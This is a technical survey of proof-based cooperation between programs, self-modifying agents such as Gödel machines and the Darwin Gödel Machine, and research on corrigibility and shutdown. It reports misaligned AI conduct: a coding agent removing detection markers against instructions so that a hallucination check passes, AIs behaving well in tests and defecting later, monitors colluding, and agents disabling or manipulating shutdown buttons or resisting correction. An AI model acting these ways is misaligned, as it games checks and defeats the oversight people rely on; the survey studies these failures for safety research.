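Language models have made it practical for agents to read code, though without proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84% of the time even after the researchers had replaced the names in the code with random strings. In another experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that received their opponent's code, and revised the programs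 between games. The programs used that code most in the first game. Later ones relied more on the history of play, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, often just repeating the opponent's last move. This works in a repeated game because a program can punish a defection after seeing it, whereas FairBot has only one move and has to predict what its opponent will do.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced the code with short documents in English. Claude Opus 4.6 read two strategies at a time and judged whether one would share a sum of money with the other or keep it all. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other strategy would share with it, won a nine-strategy tournament. Mirror is FairBot in English, but no theorem determines what happens when it meets itself, because sharing and keeping are both consistent with its rule. Claude judged that it would share,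 but another model could judge that it would keep the money without misreading the rule.

Glass objects that proof-based cooperation has worked only for agents written in a purpose-built logic, and that verifying an arbitrary program written by an adversary is hopeless in practice. In a 2013 tournament whose entrants could read each other's code, the top three programs ignored that code and played randomly. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add that a neural network's policy is a huge list of numbers that other agents cannot interpret.

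These objections hold for today's agents, but FairBot needs to prove only what its opponent does with one input, FairBot's own code. It can do this without interpreting the opponent. If the opponent is a neural network that performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps, a record of those steps is a proof, though an enormous one. FairBot could therefore cooperate safely with a network that nobody understands. The network would not be protected in the same way, because its answer would be a trained guess about FairBot, and it could give the same answer to a program that defects.

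The lack of visible code is harder to overcome. Companies rarely show competitors their models' weights, and a player who receives code also has to trust that it is the code that will run. Duclaux and colleagues studied players with partial information about each other. If both players can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, no stable pair of programs cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An AI that can distinguish tests from real use could make such a switch by behaving well in every test and defecting afterwards.

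Partial information can still be enough for cooperation when switching is harder to hide. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program and measured transparency as the share of each player's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removed. At one setting, none of the populations cooperated when transparency was 0.47, and all of them did when it was 0.48. Cooperation between programs can also be harmful. Some safety schemes have one AI monitor another, and if those two cooperated, they would be colluding against the people relying on the monitor.

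In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras accepts that language-model agents will stay opaque. The agents declare their moves through a wrapper, verified in Lean, that makes the declarations binding. They then need a proof about the wrapper and do not have to read each other's code.

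## Agents that rewrite themselves only when they have a proof

FairBot searches for a proof about its opponent before it cooperates. A program that can rewrite its own code could likewise search for a proof that a change is worthwhile, and make the change only if it finds one. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a general problem solver designed this way. The machine only has to find one rewrite that it can justify, so Gumbau Mezquita's undecidability theorem about self-modification does not rule it out.

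### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One is a problem solver that deals with the environment, and it can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs about the machine itself. The designer also supplies a utility function u, which measures success. Usually u is the total reward r that the machine can expect from the present moment t until the end of its life at T:

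u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher reasons from axioms that the designer has stored in the machine:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Initial-state axioms give the text of the starting program, including the proof searcher. This is not circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
- Environment axioms describe what the designer knows about the surroundings, which may be as little as a set of possible probability distributions.
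- Reward and utility axioms specify which inputs count as reward, what each computation costs, and how to combine them into u.
- The remaining axioms are those of arithmetic, probability and the handling of text.

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, because going through all possible proofs in order of length would take exponentially long. It gives each technique w a prior probability P(w), and in phase i, every technique with a probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ runs for 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. For example, a technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. Techniques can add to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as one that applies a rule of logic to earlier lines, so they cannot insert a false step.

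A technique can also write a candidate rewrite. The machine carries it out only after proving a "target theorem" of this form:

u(if the machine switches at time t) > u(if it does not switch at time t)

The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. Later versions might therefore stop searching for proofs, if the machine has proved that it would do better without searching.

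### What its optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite made this way is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem, the utility of not switching, already includes every rewrite it might find later. If a much better rewrite were likely to turn up tomorrow, waiting would have the higher utility and the target theorem would be false.

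The theorem shows that a rewrite is "optimal" only compared with what the searcher would otherwise do, so there may be a far better program that the searcher would never reach. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. For example, an axiom could state that a robot's battery has twice its real capacity without contradicting any other axiom. The robot could correctly derive from it that some rewrite is worthwhile, and then run out of power halfway through its work.

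The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments no target theorem is provable, and that the machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove. He also describes a favourable case, in which the initial solver begins with a long set-up phase although pressing a lever would bring reward immediately. In that case, a short proof shows that the machine should skip the set-up.

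He also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast, but this is harder than it looks, because a faster searcher is valuable only if the rewrites it finds are good. The machine would therefore need to prove in advance that it can rely on its own later proofs.

### Why a parent cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff isolated this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it approves building a very similar agent, which approves building another, so that the design and its goals repeat like tiles on a floor.

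Suppose that a program controls the valves of a waterworks. For any action b, let S(b) be the sentence "doing b keeps the pressure within its limits". The program does b only if it has proved S(b) in some system of axioms T. It now has the chance to hand control to a successor that follows the same rule on a much faster computer. The parent cannot work out what the successor will do, because then it would not need the successor. It has to rely on general facts about how the successor reasons, a requirement that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle. The parent's reasoning would go like this, with □ again meaning "T proves that":

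1. The successor's code shows that it does b only if it has a proof of S(b). So if the successor does b, then □S(b).
2. The parent wants to conclude that if the successor does b, then S(b).
3. To get from line 1 to line 2, it needs □S(b) → S(b) for every action b that the successor might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(b) → S(b) only if T already proves S(b).

The parent can therefore approve the successor only by proving the safety of each action separately, including actions the parent would never have thought of. Unsafe actions are harder to handle because S(b) is false for them, so the parent would have to show that the successor will never find a proof of S(b). T cannot show this, for the same reason that PA cannot prove that a search for proofs will fail. Löb's theorem, which allowed two FairBots to cooperate, here stops an agent from approving a faster copy of itself, even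 though the agent would act on the same proofs if it found them.

### Successors with weaker axioms

The parent can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms than its own. Let T₀ be T, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves about safety is true, and so on up to T₅. An agent that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five replacements the agent uses T₀, and it can approve only something weaker still. An agent whose axioms include all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on has to pick a particular level for its successor, and after that each replacement must again use a lower level until one reaches T₀.

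Ordinary set theory, known as ZFC, has infinitely many axioms, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite number of them. An agent that uses all of ZFC could therefore build a successor that uses a thousand of the axioms, and prove those axioms consistent. The successor could not prove its own axioms consistent, so it would have to give its own successor a weaker set.

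A builder could start with a billion levels, more than any plausible number of upgrades would use. But an agent that reconsiders its plans every second also depends on proofs it will find later. If each reconsideration used up a level, a billion would last about 32 years. The agent's power to reason would also depend on how many generations came before it, which is irrelevant to the waterworks.

Letting T trust itself completely is worse, because by Löb's theorem it would then prove everything. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the obstacle alongside this opposite danger, which appears in the procrastination paradox. Suppose agents take turns forever, and one of them must eventually press a button. Each agent presses it unless it can prove that a later one will. An agent that trusts its successors' proofs can argue that the next agent will either press the button or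 have a proof that someone after it will, and conclude that it can wait. Every agent argues this way, so nobody ever presses the button.

### Stronger axioms, or a smaller demand

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and the reasoning power never falls below a set level. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related idea in working software. They used HOL4, one of a family of proof assistants based on higher-order logic (HOL), to reason about an "inner" copy of HOL. They assumed that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite set so big that ordinary set theory can't prove it exists. This assumption gives a model of set theory, and Kumar had already shown that such a model yields a model of HOL (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). Everything that HOL proves is true in that model. The software then shows that a given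 sentence φ means the same inside the model as outside it, so HOL4 can infer φ from "φ is provable in inner HOL".

The inner copy cannot use the same assumption to trust a further copy. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which lets the reasoning be repeated several times. They intended this for systems that replace themselves, including the part that does the replacing, while always keeping some safety property. The assumption enlarges the trusted base, because HOL cannot prove that the new axioms are consistent.

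A parent can also avoid the obstacle by requiring less of its successor. The waterworks program requires a proof that its successor will keep the pressure safe. It could instead require a proof that its successor will act only on proofs in T, which line 1 of the derivation establishes without line 3. The Milawa theorem prover replaces its own proof checker in this way. It installs a faster checker only after proving that whatever the new one accepts also has a proof under the original rules. It never has to prove that those rules are sound, because people judge that from outside the system. Likewise, the engineers can see that if everything T proves about safety is true, then every agent in the waterworks chain is safe, however long the chain, although no agent in the chain can prove this.

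With this approach, the agent cannot work out from its goal which successors to approve. Its builders have to give it a rule, which may exclude a useful helper of a different design, such as one that reasons with probabilities. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a similar restriction, in which the second agent may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean some parts of its source code are off limits.

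Another possibility is to weaken the logic. Löb's theorem follows from self-referring sentences together with three conditions. Applied to knowledge, these require an agent to know what follows from its knowledge, know that it has that knowledge, and know everything it can prove. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and offers two replacements that remain consistent. Any such replacement has to drop or restrict at least one of the three conditions, so the agent loses some reasoning that people would ordinarily accept.

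### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which concerns proof, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). That year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied a system that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Let L be the sentence "this system gives L a probability below one half". If the system had exact access to its own probabilities, it could not give L a consistent one. If the value were below one half, the system could determine that L is true and should give it a probability of 1. Otherwise, it could determine that L is false and should give it 0. The four therefore gave the system access to its own probabilities to within any error above zero, but never exactly. It can then give L a probability of exactly one half without being able to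 determine whether the value is slightly below that. They proved that a consistent assignment of this kind exists, but no program can compute it.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them day by day. No fast betting strategy can win unlimited money from these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. One consequence is a kind of self-trust. Given that its future probability for a statement will be above 90%, its present probability for that statement is roughly 90% or more. The guarantee holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long the errors last, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction to make decisions.

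By Demski and colleagues' definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. They study agents that use their original beliefs to choose the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy lists an action for every possible observation. Suppose one policy has a robot rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, and another has it only pretend to solder and then behave exactly as the rewired robot would have. If the robot's rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, both policies have the same expected utility, so the robot never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

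We learn little about successors from that theorem, because its agent settles all its future actions in one calculation. Demski and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses each action separately, which can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red now, and so can end up with $5 instead of $10. The second theorem assumes that no such traps exist. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for more realistic ones.

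Even the better versions show only that the agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, and an indifferent agent might still do it. They also assume logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent has nothing to gain from a successor that proves theorems faster, which was the case that caused the problem. *Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens one of the assumptions by requiring only that the agent's misplaced faith in its own choices shrink to zero on average as it learns.

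### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. In their example, whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that helps one set-up may make another perform worse. A better theorem prover would not solve this, because nobody has axioms that describe how a language model will respond to a new tool.

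Their system starts with one simple coding agent, made of ordinary code around a fixed language model. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent examines logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on up to 200 programming tasks. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if its score has dropped.

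After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, which are repairs to real Python software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a language model choose the best. The gains held when Zhang and colleagues switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution.

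These scores cover only the tasks in the tests, whereas a target theorem would have covered the rest of the machine's life and every later rewrite. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate the winner's ability. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent's score barely changed. Zhang and colleagues also assume, without proof, that an agent that is better at coding tasks is better at improving itself. The benchmarks do not measure safety. To keep the experiments safe, the researchers relied on isolated computers, time limits and human monitoring, and they reported no harmful behaviour.

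In a separate experiment, researchers asked the system to fix a fault in its language model, which sometimes made up results from tools it had never run. The program inserted markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers, against instructions, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. The scoring code was hidden from the agents, and they cheated this way more often when they could see it.

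### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) restores part of the assurance lost when a system tests its changes instead of proving them. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, the chance that at least one of 20 useless changes passes is 64%. Statistical errors accumulate in this way, unlike errors in a machine-checked proof. Wu and colleagues therefore set one limit on risk for the whole series of changes and divide it among the tests. If the limit is 5%, for example, the first test might be allowed 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. Later changes then need stronger evidence, so the system tests more and misses more real improvements. The guarantee also applies only to the chosen evaluation.

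The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from Wang and colleagues at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) presents this as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal, and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a theorem that an agent that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. The theorem's guarantee does not apply to the actual system, which has to estimate the value because it depends on descendants that do not exist yet.

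*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond programming and lets the agent also edit the procedure that generates changes. Tests are still the only evidence that a change is good. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a self-improvement program for language models and shows that, with a proof-based evaluator, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and has the same optimality guarantee. The user has to supply the axioms and the utility function, which the program can read but not change. The axioms would have to describe how a language model responds to changes in its own code, and Zhang and colleagues found that nobody could write such a description.

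### The criterion that the proof preserves

Requiring a proof would not have prevented the trick with the markers. A Gödel machine whose utility function was the same score could have found a valid proof that removing the markers would raise that score. The requirement protects a system from changes that do worse than expected by its own criterion, but its builders choose that criterion.

A Gödel machine judges each rewrite by its present utility function, even if the rewrite would change that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to modify itself is harmless to an agent only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judged the future by whatever function it would have by then could give itself one that is always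 satisfied, and stop working. Using the current function prevents this kind of failure, but it also preserves any mistake the function already contains. If the engineers at the waterworks had set the pressure limit ten times too high, every successor would keep that limit and have a valid proof that it was doing so.

Kumar (2017) thought proofs about AI were premature because the specifications for AI were still unclear, but made an exception for reasoning about successors. The exception makes sense because researchers can study how an agent passes on a criterion without knowing what the criterion should be. For the same reason, success would not help solve the third of Yudkowsky's 2005 problems, turning a human intention into an invariant. Demski expects that research on agents trusting their successors could succeed completely without giving much insight into when people should trust an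 AI.

Stable goals can also make mistakes harder to fix. If the engineers notice the wrong pressure limit and try to install a corrected program, the agent will use its current criterion to compare the new program with its own, and may find the new one worse.

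## Agents designed to accept interruption and shutdown

A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown and does not try to prevent them. The waterworks agent is not corrigible, because it may reject its engineers' correction. Several researchers have tried to prove that some design is corrigible. Others have aimed for a weaker property, that interruptions do not change what an agent learns to do. A single term in an agent's learning rule can determine whether it has this weaker property.

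### One robot, two learning rules

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A more capable robot might learn to disable its off switch.

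Suppose that carrying is worth 10, sorting 6 and standing still 0. The robot keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the value of each action a in each situation s. After each action it moves the estimate a little way towards a target, which is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. Two standard learning rules use different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the estimate for the *best* action in the next situation)
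- Sarsa: r + γ × (the estimate for the action the robot *actually takes* in the next situation)

Here r is the immediate reward, and the discount γ is the weight given to a reward one step later. Suppose γ is 1 and going outside brings no reward in itself. On half its trips outside, an interruption forces the robot to stand still. Carrying is still the best action there, so Q-learning's target for going outside is always 10, and its estimate stays at 10. Sarsa's target is 10 on half the trips and 0 on the others, so its estimate falls to about 5. The Q-learning robot therefore keeps going outside, while the Sarsa robot stays inside and sorts boxes for a reward of 6.

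Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with one change to its update rule. After an interruption, the rule uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it.

How the interruption is recorded in the robot's data also matters. In this example, it is recorded as the robot standing still and earning 0. If it were recorded as the robot trying to carry a box and earning 0, Q-learning would also lower its estimate to 5. Orseau and Armstrong therefore build the interruption into the agent, as a temporary replacement of its policy.

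"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The paper's proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so a button that interrupts it can't always work at first. On one schedule that the proof allows, the button works 90% of the time on the agent's hundredth visit to a situation and 99% on its ten-thousandth. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other. That isn't true after an irreversible accident, such as a robot driving off a cliff, and preventing such accidents is one of the main reasons to have a button. Another theorem in the paper drops this assumption, but it concerns an idealised agent that no computer could run.

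Ignoring interruptions is also the wrong behaviour when they are predictable. A robot that shuts down at two every morning should finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can always be made safe in this way. Developers train language models largely with such methods.

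### Compensation for shutdown

An agent that plans ahead doesn't need to experience an interruption to see that it would get in the way of its goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what utility function would make such an agent treat its shutdown button properly. They set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if its programmers press the button.
2. It does not try to prevent them from pressing it.
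3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose that an agent gets a utility of 10 from normal work and 4 from shutting down on command, and that the chance of someone pressing the shutdown button is one half. The agent's expected utility is 7, so it would give up almost 3 units of utility to make sure that nobody presses the button. If shutting down had a utility of 20, the agent would try to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming.

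Armstrong's technique of utility indifference balances the two cases. Let U_N be the utility for normal work and U_S the utility for shutting down properly. The agent takes an action a, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. It receives U_N if they have not pressed it and U_S + f(a) if they have, where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

and E means the expected value. In the example f is 6, so the agent expects 10 in both cases and would pay nothing to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down on command, because f depends only on its earlier action and cannot affect the choice that remains.

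Soares and colleagues found that this agent fails the fourth requirement. For example, the agent might write the software for cranes on a building site. Making the cranes obey the button would lower its normal utility by 0.01. If the cranes kept moving after a press, U_S would be −1,000 instead of 4. With obedient cranes, the agent expects 9.99 whether or not anyone presses the button. With disobedient cranes, it expects 10 in both cases, because f rises to 1,010 after a press and cancels the penalty. The agent therefore chooses disobedient cranes, which give it 0.01 more utility.

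It can also fail the third. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] would be 10, and the compensation would raise the agent's payoff after tails to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people would press the button.

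Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the compensation differently might solve the coin problem, but that the crane problem was closely tied to how the technique works. They also had no good definition of U_S. A crane that stops immediately with a load in the air may be more dangerous than one that finishes its movement. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, later constructed a safety layer whose key parts the agent has an incentive to protect. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", but in others an outside force may be strong enough to break the layer.

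### Reading incentives off a diagram

Tom Everitt and colleagues developed a way to find some of these incentives without having to think up examples like the cranes and coins. They draw a causal influence diagram, which has one node for the agent's decision, one for its utility, and others for the things that connect them. An arrow means one thing directly influences another.

A diagram for a simple robot might have four nodes in a row: decision → button works → hours worked → utility. The robot can damage the button, a working button can shorten its hours, and its utility depends on those hours. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. The button lies on such a path, so this design may give the robot a reason to disable it. Whether it does depends on the specific probabilities and utilities,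 but without such a path, no choice of these values could create the incentive.

Under utility indifference, the designers calculate the robot's utility from the hours it *would* have worked if nobody had pressed the button. In the diagram, no arrow then leads to the utility from the button or from the hours actually worked, so the robot has no reason either to disable the button or to keep it working. If the button's wires are in the way of a job, the robot will cut them, and it will then keep working when someone presses the button.

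The rule depends on an accurate diagram, since a missing arrow can hide an incentive. It also assumes that the agent maximises the quantity in the utility node. The designer of a planning program knows what that quantity is because it is in the code. Training a neural network with a reward does not put the reward into the network, so the trained network may pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training, or nothing that a single utility function describes. The diagram then describes the training set-up and may be wrong about the network.

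### Five utilities with different weights

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to make obedience outweigh everything else. His assistant plays a game with a person, in which each may know things the other doesn't. It can propose an action and wait for approval, disable the off-switch and act alone, or switch itself off. Five utilities score what it does:

| Utility | Score |
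|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off |
| U₂, access to the switch | 0 if the chance that the switch works stays the same, down to −1 if it changes |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if everything the assistant tells the person is true, otherwise −1 |
| U₄, caution | 0 if a range of other goals remain as achievable as before, down to −1 if they do not |
| U₅, the task | between −B and B |

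The assistant maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅ and must be far enough apart that no gain in a later term can make up for a loss in an earlier one. If B is 10 and any breach of caution scores the full −1, the weights 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are sufficient. If the assistant waits but everything else goes wrong, it scores 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10. If it acts alone and everything else goes perfectly, it scores −43 + 22 + 10 = −11, so it always waits. Similar comparisons show that it never lies and never chooses a high-impact message when a low-impact one is available.

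The theorem is exact for this one-round game, but some of the safety comes from the game's rules. If the assistant waits, the person's off switch works, because the game has no move for waiting and then ignoring the answer. The assistant may still choose the true, low-impact messages most likely to win approval for its task, and these can mislead the person. Soares and colleagues had already warned against adding penalties for deception to a goal, because the agent then has a reason to look for forms of manipulation that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

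Nayebi also proves that a corrigible assistant need not be beneficial. If its action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the person approves everything, the assistant obeys perfectly and does harm. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the person switches the assistant off whenever the action looks worse than stopping, and that switching off is not harmful on average.

### Errors in what the assistant has learned

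Nobody can write down exact formulas for truthfulness or caution in the real world, so developers would have to train networks to estimate the five utilities. Nayebi bounds the damage from their errors. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has a high impact is at most

C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where ε_model is the largest error in the estimated total, ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's plan falls short of the best one, and C is smaller when the safety margins are wider. In the example, waiting beats acting by at least 1, truth beats lying by 3 and caution beats impact by 1, so C = 1 + 1/3 + 1 ≈ 2.3. With errors of 0.01 in the estimate and 0.02 in the plan, the probability is at most 14%.

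The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires ε_model to bound the error in *every* possible history. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in one situation in a million. If its estimate there is too high, an assistant that searches for high-scoring plans may choose one that leads to that situation. Developers can measure the average error on test data, but no amount of such data gives them the bound the theorem requires.

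Over several rounds, the assistant might break a rule now for the sake of later rewards. To exclude this, the proof requires every safety margin to be larger than

ε₀ = 2Mγ / (1 − γ)

where M is the largest score possible in one round (119 in the example). Nayebi puts the limit on γ as high as 1/3, but the conditions are stricter than that. The margin for caution is always smaller than α₄, while M is larger than 4α₄, because α₁, α₂ and α₃ all exceed α₄. At γ = 1/9, ε₀ equals M/4, which is already more than α₄. The theorem therefore covers only agents that count a reward two rounds away at less than 1/81 of its value. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to a smaller range. This cannot help once γ reaches 1/2, because in a long game the later rounds can then matter as much as the present one, whatever the range.

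A small γ weakens the bound on failures, which contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. If γ is 1/10, that factor is about 1.1 billion after ten rounds, so even tiny errors make the bound useless. The theorem does guarantee that an assistant with no errors never breaks the rules. Another result limits the gradual loss of human control, which Nayebi represents as a meter running from 0 to 1. Over 100 rounds, however, this result shows only that the chance of the meter ever passing 0.9 is at most 99.6%.

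Nayebi satisfies the requirement about other agents by stipulating that every agent the assistant creates inherits the same five utilities. An attacker might overwrite these utilities, and because of the halting problem, no procedure can decide whether each agent an attacker could produce will ever break the rules. A verifier can check for violations if it considers only the first H steps. Nayebi's test runs the agent in a simulator many times, adds random noise to protect private data, and passes the agent if the estimated violation rate is below one quarter.

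He calls this region a "decidable island", but his definition of safety requires a violation rate of exactly zero, and the test does not establish that. An agent that broke the rules in one run out of ten would usually pass. If the agent and its surroundings involve no chance, a single run of H steps shows whether the agent breaks the rules, but only from that starting point and within those H steps.

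### Agents that do not care how long they run

Nayebi's assistant asks permission before everything it does. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers agents that work independently and can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. He proves three theorems. The first is that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The second is that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third is that patient agents will accept a loss now to influence the button later, and more patient agents will accept a larger loss.

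The conditions sound harmless. The agent must have consistent preferences, plan by predicting its own later choices, and care about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. The second theorem also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that if it has no preference between two options, slightly improving one makes the agent prefer it. For example, if such an agent were neutral between working for an hour and working for a day, it would prefer the day if the day became slightly more productive.

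*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes designing agents with incomplete preferences, which people often have. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley's agents have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent. They may prefer one two-hour life to another, but they have no preference between a two-hour life and a one-hour life, however much more they would achieve in the longer one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it could not affect when it will be shut down.

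For example, suppose that an agent makes paperclips and has an even chance of being shut down after one hour or running for two. It would make 5 paperclips in one hour and 100 in two. It could use one paperclip's worth of wire to jam the shutdown button, which would cut the chance of early shutdown to 1%. An ordinary maximiser would jam the button, because that raises the expected number of paperclips from 52.5 to about 98. A POST-agent compares the options separately for each run length. It leaves the button alone, because jamming it would mean 4 paperclips instead of 5 in the one-hour run and 99 instead of 100 in the two-hour run. This works even though nobody wanted an agent that cares only about paperclips. Thornley regards that as the proposal's main advantage, because developers would not have to get the agent's goals right first.

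The agent won't give up paperclips to live longer, but it would take the button apart if the wire inside could make one extra paperclip, because it prefers 6 paperclips to 5 and 101 to 100. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, and combines them with priorities that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh.

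Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This narrows the gap between the theorem and a trained network, because nobody has to find a utility function in the weights. The training method hides the agent's earlier choices from it and reduces its reward each time it chooses a run of the same length again, so its best strategy is to choose lengths at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in small grid worlds, where the agents could collect coins and press a button to delay the end of the game. The agents learned to choose each length almost equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

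Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such an agent wastes opportunities. If a game lasts two moves and three more would let the agent collect a second coin, an ordinary agent learns to extend the game. A POST-agent extends it only half the time, and would do the same if the extra moves were worth a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness, which compares the agent only with the best result for each game length, differs from the usual meaning of the word.

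### From ideal agents to trained ones

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems show shutdown to be a serious problem. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent that prefers to keep running might still stop when asked. The request is evidence that something is going wrong, and an agent that respects human wishes will care whether it has defied them. Such an agent violates Thornley's condition that tampering does not matter in itself.

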